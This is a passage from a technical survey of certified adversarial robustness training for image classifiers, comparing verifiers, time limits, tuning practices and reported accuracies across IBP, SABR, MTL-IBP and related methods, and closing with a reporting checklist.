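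### Proved, refuted or undecided

Each image ends up proved (every margin is positive on the whole box), refuted (the program has found a permitted input that the network misclassifies) or undecided.

*CTBENCH* evaluates its MTL-IBP network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2/255. The network misclassifies 2,118 unperturbed images, and attacks succeed on another 1,113. The verifier proves 6,441 robust and leaves 328 undecided.

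The 328 undecided images have to count as uncertified, because certified accuracy is supposed to be a lower limit on true robust accuracy. If all of them are vulnerable, the true figure is 64.41%. Leaving them out of the total would give 6,441 out of 9,672, or 66.6%, which could be too high. Counting them as robust would give the adversarial accuracy, 67.69%, which is an upper limit.

More time can move an image from undecided to proved or refuted, but never from proved to refuted or from refuted to proved. A longer time limit can therefore raise certified accuracy and lower adversarial accuracy, which narrows the gap between them.

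### Time limits

De Palma's 2026 experiments allow up to 600 seconds per image, down from 1,800 in De Palma and colleagues' earlier paper on expressive losses. *CTBENCH* allows 1,000 seconds per image for every network, including the adversarially trained ones.

Without a time limit, some verification runs would never finish, and even with one they can take very long. The PGD-trained network in *CTBENCH* withstands attacks on 7,241 of the CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255. If each of these images used the full 1,000 seconds allowed, the run would take 84 days on one GPU, which is presumably why Mao and colleagues stopped after ten images.

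Networks from certified training take far less time to certify. De Palma reports less than 8 hours for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and about 12 days for the 50,000 test images of ImageNet64, or about 21 seconds per image.

The amount of computation done within a time limit depends on the hardware. De Palma's cluster contained several generations of GPU, from the GTX 1080 Ti to the A100, and a faster GPU can process more branches in 600 seconds. Someone repeating the experiment on other hardware may get a slightly different certified accuracy for the same network.

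### How the verifiers bound and split

A branch-and-bound verifier needs a method for bounding each branch and a rule for choosing the next split. According to De Palma, the leading programs have converged on fast linear bounds, with extra terms for constraints that the plain relaxation ignores. They usually split on ReLUs.

Network D shows what the extra terms do. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and its margin depends only on their sum s:

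m = 1.25 + ReLU(s) − ReLU(s + 1)

The sum s lies between −2 and 2. The network's smallest margin is 0.25, which occurs whenever s is zero or more, so the network is robust. IBP treats the two ReLUs as independent and computes the lower bound on the margin as 1.25 + 0 − 3 = −1.75.

A linear relaxation uses αs as a lower line for ReLU(s) and ¾(s + 2) as an upper line for ReLU(s + 1). CROWN's rule sets α to 0 here, and the bound is again −1.75. But the lower line is valid for any α between 0 and 1. A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient steps to raise the bound, which in this case equals

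−0.25 − 2|α − ¾|

The best slope is ¾. It raises the bound to −0.25, which is much better but still not positive, so the verifier has to split. Splitting on ReLU(s) gives two branches:

- If s ≥ 0, both ReLUs are active and the margin is 1.25 + s − (s + 1) = 0.25.
- If s ≤ 0, ReLU(s) is zero and s + 1 lies between −1 and 1. The upper line for ReLU(s + 1) is now (s + 2)/2, so the margin is at least 0.25 − s/2.

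In the second branch, 0.25 − s/2 is never below 0.25. But linear bound propagation minimizes this expression over the whole input box, where s can be 2 and the value falls to −0.75. Shrinking the box doesn't help, because the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 cuts it diagonally, so each input on its own can still take any value from −1 to 1.

β-CROWN uses the condition by adding a term βs to the bound, with β ≥ 0. This term is never positive where s ≤ 0, so the bound remains sound on the branch. With β = ½, the two terms in s cancel and the bound is 0.25 over the whole box. Both branches now have a positive bound, which completes the certificate. Maleki and Adibi describe the added terms as per-neuron split constraints.

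The verifier α,β-CROWN combines the two methods and adjusts the slopes and the β multipliers jointly. OVAL is a separate branch-and-bound program, which De Palma runs with α,β-CROWN bounds.

MN-BaB also splits on ReLUs, but its bounds can include constraints that link several neurons. Raising the input of a ReLU by 1 never raises its output by more than 1, so in Network D

ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s) ≤ 1

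This proves that the margin is at least 0.25 without any split. A relaxation that encloses each ReLU separately can't express this constraint. Finding and using such constraints takes time, so they are worthwhile only if they save enough splits.

In practice the two programs give almost the same results. Mao and colleagues ran both on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and found only 15 images at 2/255, and 9 at 8/255, that one program certified and the other did not. Running both would add at most 0.15 percentage points to certified accuracy, so they use only MN-BaB.

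### Unstable ReLUs

The verifier only needs to split unstable ReLUs, which can change state inside the box, because stable ones are already linear there. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, and a network with 100,000 neurons would have 1,000 unstable ReLUs if 1% of its neurons were unstable. Good bounds make most of these splits unnecessary, but more unstable ReLUs still mean more work for the verifier.

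Counting the unstable neurons exactly is a hard problem, so Mao and colleagues find upper and lower limits on their share. IBP gives an upper limit because its intervals are too wide. They get a lower limit by evaluating the network at 50 random points in the box and counting the neurons that appear in both states. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and the total time each network took to certify.

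| Training method | Unstable, from samples (at least) | Unstable, from IBP (at most) | Certification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% | 1.26% | 36 hours |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16% | 1.69% | 53 hours |
| SABR | 1.37% | 2.82% | 44 hours |
| TAPS | 1.00% | 1.68% | 31 hours |
| STAPS | 1.32% | 2.64% | 83 hours |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53% | 3.42% | 75 hours |

STAPS and MTL-IBP take the longest to verify and are among the three networks with the most unstable neurons. The third, SABR, takes only 8 hours longer than IBP, so the number of unstable neurons is a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The total time also depends on how many images reach branch and bound. The IBP network misclassifies about a third of the images before any perturbation, and the verifier can skip these.

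The two estimates also differ more for the networks with weaker regularisation, by 1.89 points for MTL-IBP compared with 0.29 for IBP training. Some neurons that IBP counts as unstable in the MTL-IBP network may never change state, but IBP bounds are too loose to show this.

### IBP and branch and bound on the same networks

The looseness of the bounds affects certified accuracy far more than it affects the neuron count. Mao and colleagues certified the same six networks with IBP, CROWN-IBP and MN-BaB. The last column shows the share of images that remain undecided, calculated as adversarial accuracy minus certified accuracy under MN-BaB.

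| Training method | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 0.11% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 0.17% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 1.95% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 1.35% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 1.88% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 3.28% |

On the IBP-trained network, IBP certifies only 1.77 percentage points fewer images than MN-BaB. On the MTL-IBP network, IBP certifies 62 images and MN-BaB certifies 6,441, so almost every certificate for that network requires a verifier stronger than IBP.

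A different network also comes first under each verifier: the IBP-trained network under IBP, the CROWN-IBP network under CROWN-IBP, and the MTL-IBP network under MN-BaB. If there is only enough compute to run IBP after training, it is therefore better to train with IBP, even though the MTL-IBP network has higher natural accuracy and more provable robustness.

The TAPS paper has an even more extreme case. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao and colleagues varied the number of ReLU layers in the part of the network that TAPS attacks. With none, which is ordinary IBP training, IBP certified 97.83% of the images and MN-BaB 98.13%. With four, IBP certified 4.75% and MN-BaB 98.03%. The second network is almost as good as the first when certified with MN-BaB, but useless to someone who has only IBP. IBP's certified share doesn't fall steadily as the attacked part grows, however, since it was 81.89% with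 all six ReLU layers in that part.

### Choosing the loss and the verifier together

These results mean that the choice of training loss also affects which verifier is needed. Weaker regularisation usually raises natural accuracy. Up to a point it also raises certified accuracy, provided the verifier can make up for the looser IBP bounds. Beyond that point, certified accuracy falls while natural accuracy keeps rising. *CTBENCH* finds this pattern for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

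The distillation weight that gives the highest certified accuracy is higher with a stronger verifier. De Palma varied this weight, which sets how strongly the student is pulled towards the adversarially trained teacher. At 2/255, natural and adversarial accuracy rose steadily with the weight, while certified accuracy rose and then fell. Certified accuracy peaked at a lower weight with IBP and CROWN than with branch and bound, which is a stronger verifier.

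Maleki and Adibi call the mismatch between training and verification "misalignment". The network in their MNIST example was trained with semidefinite programming (SDP), a tighter and slower kind of relaxation than a linear one. Their fast verifier was linear, and their slow one used a different SDP formulation. The linear verifier certified 14% of the inputs and the SDP verifier 22%. Together they certified 36%, exactly the sum, so they seem to have certified almost entirely different inputs, although the SDP bounds are supposed to be tighter. The SDP solver's failures to converge may explain much of this, so the result isn't clean evidence about misalignment, but it does show that a verifier with tighter bounds on paper can miss inputs that a simpler one certifies.

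Running branch and bound on every candidate network takes too long when tuning a training loss. For TAPS, Mao and colleagues instead choose between candidates by TAPS accuracy, the share of inputs that pass the training estimate. Across their networks, its correlation with certified accuracy was 0.997 on CIFAR-10 and 0.914 on MNIST. That is high enough to shortlist networks, but the verifier is still needed to compute the final certified accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, they also monitor the gap between adversarial and certified accuracy. When it is large for SABR or STAPS, they increase the size of the small box in steps of 0.1 until the results stop improving.

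### The TAPS ablation on MNIST

An experiment from the 2023 TAPS paper shows what happens when the training loss does too little to help the verifier. Mao and colleagues varied w, the weight of the TAPS estimate in the gradient, on MNIST at radius 0.3 and certified the networks with MN-BaB. An asterisk marks networks they tested on only part of the test set because the run reached their two-day limit. The undecided share is again adversarial accuracy minus certified accuracy.

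| Training loss | Seconds per image | Natural | Adversarial | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 2.3 | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% | 0.22% |
| w = 1 | 4.5 | 97.86% | 93.80% | 93.36% | 0.44% |
| w = 5 | 6.9 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 0.39% |
| w = 10 | 15.7 | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% | 1.41% |
| w = 15* | 42.8 | 98.53% | 95.00% | 91.55% | 3.45% |
| w = 20* | 73.7 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 11.66% |
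| w = ∞* | 569.7 | 98.0% | 94.00% | 45.00% | 49.00% |
| TAPS alone* | 817.1 | 98.5% | 94.50% | 17.50% | 77.00% |

With w = ∞, only the TAPS estimate supplies a gradient, but the IBP loss still scales it. The last row omits the IBP loss.

Going from IBP to w = 5 triples the verification time and raises certified accuracy by 0.47 points. Between w = 5 and w = 20, the networks become harder to verify. The share of undecided images grows from 0.39% to 11.66%, and the time per image rises more than tenfold. Adversarial accuracy hardly changes over this range, so the attacks provide no evidence that the networks become less robust.

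How undecided images are counted matters especially for the last network. Errors were found for 5.5% of images, either unmodified or under attack, and the verifier proves robustness for 17.5%. Dropping the remaining 77%, which are undecided, would give a "certified accuracy" of 17.5 out of 23, or 76%.

If each undecided image took 1,000 seconds, these images would account for about 770 seconds of the 817-second average. At an average of 817 seconds per image, two days are enough for only about 210 images. The 17.5% is therefore a rough figure, but no plausible sampling error would bring it near 93%.

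The best weight depends on the task. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, certified accuracy peaked at 20.89% with w = 10 and was still 20.44% at w = 20, while the time per image rose from 0.28 seconds for IBP to 5.94 seconds. A better verifier than the 2023 version of MN-BaB might also allow larger weights on MNIST. But OVAL almost completely failed to certify De Palma's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 teachers, which shows that regularisation is still necessary.

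### Failures and their signs

The usual sign of too little regularisation is a growing gap between adversarial and certified accuracy, together with longer running times. Natural accuracy may rise. If a paper reports only natural and certified accuracy, readers can't tell whether a drop in certified accuracy means that the network is less robust or that the verifier ran out of time. The paper should therefore also give the number of undecided images, the time limit and the hardware.

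Results on a subset of the test set can also mislead. A random sample of 500 images has a margin of error of about four percentage points when the true share is near 64%, and the first 500 images may not be a random sample. The result for De Palma's ImageNet64 student was 5.6% on the first 500 images and 13.96% on the full set. A random sample would fall that far below the full-set result less than once in a million times, so the start of this test set must be unusually hard for the network or the verifier. Round percentages can be a sign that a result comes from a subset. With 200 images, for example, every result is a multiple of 0.5%.

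Someone can also certify the wrong network by mistake. Training produces several versions that are easy to confuse, such as the weights after the last step, the best checkpoint and an average over many steps. *CTBENCH* uses such an average for MTL-IBP, and a proof about the last step's weights wouldn't apply to it. A proof also might not apply to a copy with different batch normalisation statistics. Suppose Network A divided its input by a stored standard deviation, which was 1 in the verified copy and 0.6 in the released one. The smallest margin would be 0.5 in the first and 1.5 − 1/0.6 = −0.17 in the second, so the certificate wouldn't hold for the released network.

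Real discrepancies are usually much smaller and so harder to notice. A difference in natural accuracy between the verified and released networks is a clear warning, but equal accuracies don't prove the networks are the same. The safest approach is to run the verifier on the release file itself, with its stored statistics and input scaling, and publish a checksum of that file with the results.

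## Comparing methods by their reported accuracies

Papers on certified training often copy the accuracies of earlier methods from the literature, because retraining and verifying every network takes too much computation. The copied figures may reflect a different verifier or time limit, or less careful tuning. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues tried to remove these differences. They trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with every method in one code library, tuned each method, and verified all the networks with MN-BaB under the same time limit.

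The table shows their results for adversarial training (PGD), IBP, and two unsound methods, SABR and MTL-IBP. SABR runs IBP on a small box near an attacked point, and MTL-IBP averages the attack loss and the IBP loss. The last column is adversarial accuracy minus certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Natural | Certified | Adversarial | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | ≈ 0% | 72.41% | ≈ 72 points |
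| | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11 |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 1.95 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | ≈ 0% | 35.93% | ≈ 36 |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% | 0.20 |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% | 0.77 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% | 0.61 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | ≈ 0% | 33.16% | ≈ 33 |
| | IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% | 19.84% | 0.02 |
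| | SABR | 30.58% | 20.96% | 21.16% | 0.20 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 28.49% | 0.76 |

The zeros for the PGD-trained networks are based on ten images per network. The adversarial accuracies come from AutoAttack for the PGD-trained networks and from a PGD attack plus the verifier's search for the other networks. Mao and colleagues consider the two approaches about equally strong.

### Which differences in robustness are certain

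At 2/255, the interval containing the true robust accuracy is only 0.11 points wide for IBP but 3.28 points wide for MTL-IBP. The IBP network is certainly less robust than the other two certified networks, because its upper limit of 56.10% is below both of their lower limits, the smaller of which is SABR's 63.61%. The intervals for SABR and MTL-IBP overlap, so the SABR network could be more robust than the MTL-IBP network despite its lower certified accuracy.

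At 8/255, the intervals for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all overlap, so the figures don't establish any order among them. The PGD network's true robust accuracy is at most 35.93%, only 0.52 points above what the verifier proved for MTL-IBP. However, its natural accuracy is 24 points higher than MTL-IBP's, and PGD is not the strongest form of adversarial training. A network trained with EDAC, a newer method in the same benchmark, withstands attacks on 42.48% of the images.

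A narrow interval shows more precisely how robust a network is, but the network can still perform poorly. The IBP network on TinyImageNet has the narrowest interval in the table, yet it misclassifies almost three quarters of the unmodified images.

### Why the advantage shrinks at large radii

MTL-IBP beats IBP in certified accuracy by 8.42 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 7.91 points on TinyImageNet at 1/255, but by only 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Unsound training regularises less than IBP and leaves more of the proof to branch and bound, so its advantage depends on how much branch and bound can prove.

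In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) quote published results that show how much certified accuracy can depend on the verifier. For De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network at 2/255, an incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of the images, while branch and bound certified 63.24%. At 8/255 the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%, a gain of less than one point.

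When branch and bound adds so little, the network has to be easy to verify with simple bounds, and tuning moves the unsound methods back towards IBP. In *CTBENCH*, the best weight on the IBP part of the MTL-IBP loss is 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. For SABR, the radius of the box that IBP propagates grows almost nineteenfold, from 0.3/255 to 5.6/255, while the radius to be certified grows only fourfold. At 8/255, both methods therefore train on a loss much closer to IBP's, and their certified accuracies are close to IBP's.

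A better verifier would not restore the lead. For MTL-IBP at 8/255, only 0.61% of test inputs are classified correctly and withstand the attacks but remain uncertified. Certified accuracy much above 36% would require a more robust network.

MTL-IBP keeps a lead of 5.77 points in natural accuracy at 8/255, but part of that lead disappears when IBP is tuned more thoroughly, as Kaulen and colleagues' results below show.

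### What distorts published comparisons

On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best certified accuracy in the literature was 93.62%, compared with 93.10% for IBP. Mao and colleagues express the difference through the certified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy:

(100 − 93.10) / (100 − 93.62) − 1 = 8.15%

With equal conditions and tuning, the best method reached 93.95% and IBP reached 93.80%. This reduced the figure to 2.48% and the lead from 0.52 to 0.15 percentage points. Averaged over three random seeds, the lead was only 0.08 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 for each method.

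Most of this change comes from under-tuned baselines. With the published settings, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 93.18% in Mao and colleagues' code, close to the original 93.10%. Tuning then raised it to 93.80%. They warn that these figures don't cleanly separate the effect of the code from the effect of tuning, because their corrections to the code also made new settings possible.

**Batch normalisation** is the main example. Some published code used inconsistent batch statistics, which forced the weight on the ordinary loss to be zero. Mao and colleagues corrected the statistics and could then tune this weight. At small radii, a positive weight considerably improved natural and certified accuracy. They also found an error in some implementations of gradient accumulation, which splits a batch that doesn't fit into memory, computes a gradient for each part and adds the gradients up.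 These implementations normalised each part with its own statistics, so a network trained on a nominal batch of 128 images could depend on how many images fitted into memory at once.

Differences between code libraries can reverse a ranking. Mao and colleagues ran the same settings on a smaller five-layer network in their own library, *CTBENCH*, and in De Palma and colleagues' library. In *CTBENCH*, IBP ranked first, with a certified accuracy of 92.88%, compared with 92.62% for SABR and 92.49% for MTL-IBP. In the other library, IBP ranked last, with 81.81%, compared with 90.87% for SABR and 91.45% for MTL-IBP. The settings were tuned in *CTBENCH*, which may have favoured that library.

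Choosing the best of several seeds raises the reported accuracy without improving the method. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers train with three seeds and report the best result. If results are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the standard deviation is 0.37 points, so choosing the best of three would add about 0.3 points.

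Mao and colleagues use a single fixed seed for their main results. This avoids choosing among seeds, but tuning with one seed can still favour settings that happen to work well with it. At 2/255, MTL-IBP averages 64.00% over three seeds, compared with 64.41% in the main results, and IBP averages 55.32%, compared with 55.99%. At 8/255, IBP averages 34.99%, SABR 34.97% and MTL-IBP 35.23%, with standard deviations of up to 0.62, so the order of the methods could easily be due to chance.

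Differences in verifier and time limit can affect reported accuracies more than the other factors discussed here when one paper uses IBP and another uses branch and bound. But the choice between modern branch-and-bound programs matters little.

Tuning on the test images makes every method's reported accuracy higher than it would be on new images. Mao and colleagues, De Palma and most earlier researchers in this field tune this way, so their comparisons may still be fair, although the method with the most settings to tune may benefit the most.

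Even *CTBENCH* has an under-tuned method. For SABR and STAPS, Mao and colleagues mostly kept the relative size of the small box from the literature, tried larger values when certification was difficult, and never searched systematically for smaller ones. On TinyImageNet, they used a relative size of 0.4 for SABR and certified 20.96% of the images. De Palma used 0.004 and certified 26.46% on average, with natural accuracy about ten points higher.

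### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Tuning also requires choosing what to maximise. Mao and colleagues maximise certified accuracy, while De Palma and colleagues maximise the sum of certified and natural accuracy. Their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 reflect these choices. Mao and colleagues' network has higher certified accuracy (64.41% against 63.24%), and De Palma and colleagues' network has higher natural accuracy (80.11% against 78.82%).

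Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods by their Pareto fronts. One network dominates another if its natural and certified accuracies are both at least as high and at least one is higher. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that none of its other networks dominates, and it shows how much certified accuracy the method can achieve at each level of natural accuracy.

They searched for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP as follows:

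1. Define a wide range for every setting, including the learning rate, the lengths of the training phases, the training radius and the parameters specific to each method.
2. Train a network and measure its natural accuracy. Estimate its certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, which are fast but incomplete.
3. Fit a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to the results so far. Use it to pick the settings that should most enlarge the area under the front.
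4. Repeat until 100 networks are trained. Run the whole search with three seeds, giving 300 networks per method and benchmark.
5. Run α,β-CROWN on the networks from the combined front, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Where several networks have almost the same accuracies, verify only one of them.

The search starts from random settings and uses no previously successful ones. It also ignores networks with extreme trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy. At 2/255, for example, a network needs at least 60% natural and 40% certified accuracy to be considered.

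The table compares selected networks from these fronts with earlier results. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Radius | Method | Original papers | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84%, 52.85% | 67.49%, 55.99% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52%, 53.97% | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
| | SABR | 79.24%, 62.84% | 77.86%, 63.61% | 80.15%, 64.44% |
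| | MTL-IBP | 80.11%, 63.24% | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94%, 34.97% | 48.51%, 35.28% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29%, 33.38% | 48.25%, 32.59% | 52.47%, 34.41% |
| | SABR | 52.38%, 35.13% | 52.71%, 35.34% | 56.06%, 34.26% |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35%, 35.44% | 54.28%, 35.41% | 54.18%, 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92%, 17.87% | 26.77%, 19.82% | 32.12%, 21.60% |
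| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62%, 17.93% | 28.44%, 22.14% | 30.82%, 22.20% |
| | SABR | 28.85%, 20.46% | 30.58%, 20.96% | 42.10%, 27.42% |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56%, 26.09% | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.75%, 30.67% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy over CROWN-IBP falls from 9.3 points in the original papers to 7.3 in *CTBENCH* and 3.6 here. Unsound training still wins at this radius, but most of the published advantage over the best sound method came from poor tuning of that method. (Kaulen and colleagues also ran CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 with separate bounds for each margin, which worked better than the faster version that bounds the loss directly.)

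The weight on the ordinary loss was one of the most influential settings for IBP and CROWN-IBP. Recent work had dropped the ordinary loss, but Kaulen and colleagues often got better trade-offs by keeping it. Some of the improvement in the "sound" methods may therefore come from training on a combined loss that is not strictly an upper bound.

When Kaulen and colleagues combined the four fronts for each benchmark, only SABR and MTL-IBP contributed to the combined front at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. SABR was generally better at high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed, and the differences between them were small. IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the best certified accuracy among networks with high natural accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP were better where certified accuracy was higher. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP reached 94.00%, slightly above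 the best result in *CTBENCH* for any method. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training can't improve much further on that benchmark.

The fast verifiers in step 2 may have put the unsound methods at a disadvantage. Networks that need branch and bound score poorly in the search, so the search may discard them before branch and bound runs. The rank correlation between the fast estimate and the final certified accuracy was only 0.33 for the MTL-IBP networks on the front at 2/255, compared with 1.00 for IBP at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues could compute these correlations only for networks that reached the front, so the number of good networks the search missed is unknown.

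They also tuned on the test set, to stay comparable with earlier work. To measure the effect, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images as a validation set. The new fronts were always strictly worse on the test set at 2/255, and almost always at 8/255. This supports their claim that published accuracies are inflated, although if the validation set left fewer images for training, that would explain part of the drop.

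The choice of random seed also affects the fronts, because the search trains each network only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three seeds, some no longer belonged on the front. They count a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they observed. That threshold is lenient for the most variable methods, because if two single results each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.7.

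The method requires a lot of computation, but most of it can be avoided when the aim is only to find the front. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 fronts almost unchanged. At 2/255, it cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. These are six- to sevenfold reductions, smaller than the more than tenfold reduction that Kaulen and colleagues report. The shorter limit also lowers certified accuracy, so it is unsuitable for measuring accuracies that others will compare with results from longer runs.

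### How much distillation adds

De Palma measured the effect of distillation by training networks with and without it using the same code. The version without distillation is CC-IBP, and the distilled version also learns from an adversarially trained teacher. The table gives means over six training runs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
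| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 ± 0.29% | 63.51 ± 0.25% |
| | with distillation | 81.59 ± 0.15% | 64.43 ± 0.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13 ± 0.32% | 34.89 ± 0.39% |
| | with distillation | 55.18 ± 0.25% | 35.05 ± 0.50% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31 ± 0.40% | 26.45 ± 0.24% |
| | with distillation | 43.86 ± 0.21% | 27.61 ± 0.21% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41 ± 0.95% | 13.56 ± 0.15% |
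| | with distillation | 28.62 ± 0.94% | 14.12 ± 0.19% |

Natural accuracy rose on every benchmark, by 1.05 to 2.55 points. Certified accuracy rose by about half a point to just over one point at the small radii, and the intervals do not overlap. At 8/255, the 0.16-point difference is well within the uncertainty.

De Palma also added distillation to SABR and MTL-IBP, with four runs each. At 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 63.21 ± 0.13% to 64.09 ± 0.28% for MTL-IBP and from 63.54 ± 0.46% to 64.33 ± 0.61% for SABR. The SABR intervals overlap, but the gain of 0.79 points is slightly larger than its uncertainty of about ±0.76. For independent means, the uncertainty of the difference is smaller than the sum of the separate uncertainties, which here is ±1.07. At 8/255, neither method gained certified accuracy.

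These experiments are good evidence that distillation improves the baselines De Palma trained, but they don't show how much it would improve a more thoroughly tuned baseline. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues trained a SABR network without distillation that has 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy, close to the distilled CC-IBP average. On TinyImageNet, their MTL-IBP network has about three points more certified accuracy than the distilled average and about four points less natural accuracy. The two groups used different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning, so settling the question would require adding distillation to Kaulen and colleagues' search.

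### Lipschitz networks at 8/255

All the methods above train ordinary ReLU networks, and a front built only from them can miss a better alternative. SortNet uses an architecture that is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that if no input coordinate changes by more than ε, no class score changes by more than ε. The margin between two scores therefore changes by at most 2ε. If the predicted class's score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε at the original image, a single pass through the network certifies the prediction without branch and bound.

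De Palma quotes SortNet's published results alongside those of the distilled CC-IBP network from the first of the six runs:

| Dataset and radius | SortNet: natural, certified | Distilled CC-IBP: natural, certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72%, 56.94% | 81.55%, 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84%, 40.39% | 55.13%, 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69%, 18.18% | 43.78%, 27.88% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 14.79%, 9.54% | 28.17%, 13.96% |

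At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is almost five points higher at nearly the same natural accuracy. Its 40.39% is also above the adversarial accuracies of the IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP networks in *CTBENCH*, which are at most 36.11%, so a weak verifier for the ReLU networks can't explain the difference. SortNet is certainly more robust than those networks on this test set. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. At the small radii, SortNet has much lower natural and certified accuracy, so neither architecture is better in general.

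Randomised smoothing does worse on these ℓ∞ boxes. Mao and colleagues cite best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255 for a recent adaptive version.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample of images would give a different accuracy. For a certified accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

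With p = 64.4%, this is about 0.9 points either way on 10,000 images and 4.2 points on 500. De Palma's confidence intervals don't include this error, because all the training runs used the same test images. The interval of ±0.24 for the distilled network at 2/255 measures only variation between runs. More training runs would narrow that interval but wouldn't reduce the 0.9-point error.

The formula also assumes a random sample, which the first 500 images of a test set may not be.

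A comparison between two networks can be more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because both are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same ones. Mao and colleagues counted certificates for six networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. All six had a certificate for 4,311 of the images, compared with about 507 expected if their results were independent.

The margin of error for the difference between two networks' accuracies depends on how many images the networks disagree on. Suppose the verifier certifies 540 images only for MTL-IBP and 460 only for SABR. The difference is 80 images, or 0.80 points, as in *CTBENCH*, and its margin of error is about 1.96 · √1000 / 10,000, or 0.62 points. If the two networks' results were independent, they would disagree on about 4,600 images and the margin would be 1.33 points. Papers usually publish only the two accuracies, which are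 not enough to determine the number of disagreements.

### A checklist for reporting

A paper that compares certified training methods should include the following:

- **Test images:** the dataset, the radius in original pixel units, the number of images and how the researchers selected them.
- **Accuracies:** natural, certified and adversarial accuracy on the same images, with the number of undecided cases.
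- **Verification:** the verifier and its version, its settings, the time limit per image and the hardware, as well as the attack behind the adversarial accuracy.
- **Baselines:** results from the same code and verifier as the new method, or a clear label on any figure copied from another paper.
- **Tuning:** the range of settings, the number of networks tried for each method, the quantity maximised and the images used to choose between settings. These should not be the test images.
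- **Seeds:** the number of training runs, with their mean and spread instead of the best result.
- **Batch normalisation:** which inputs supply the statistics during training, and which statistics the final network uses.
- **Trade-offs:** several networks per method, covering a range of natural accuracies.
- **Uncertainty:** the sampling error of each accuracy and, for each pair of methods, the number of images certified for only one of them.
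- **Alternatives:** the best published result at the same radius from any kind of network, including Lipschitz networks.
- **Files:** the code, the trained weights and the verifier's result for each image.

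## Checking that the verifier itself is right

The certified accuracies compared above all depend on a program carrying out its proofs correctly. Even when a method is sound on paper, a mistake in the code or rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can cause the program to issue false certificates, meaning certificates for inputs whose box contains a point the network misclassifies.

### Why false certificates are hard to notice

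The direct way to expose a false certificate is to find a counterexample the verifier missed, but most verifiers run an attack before attempting a proof.

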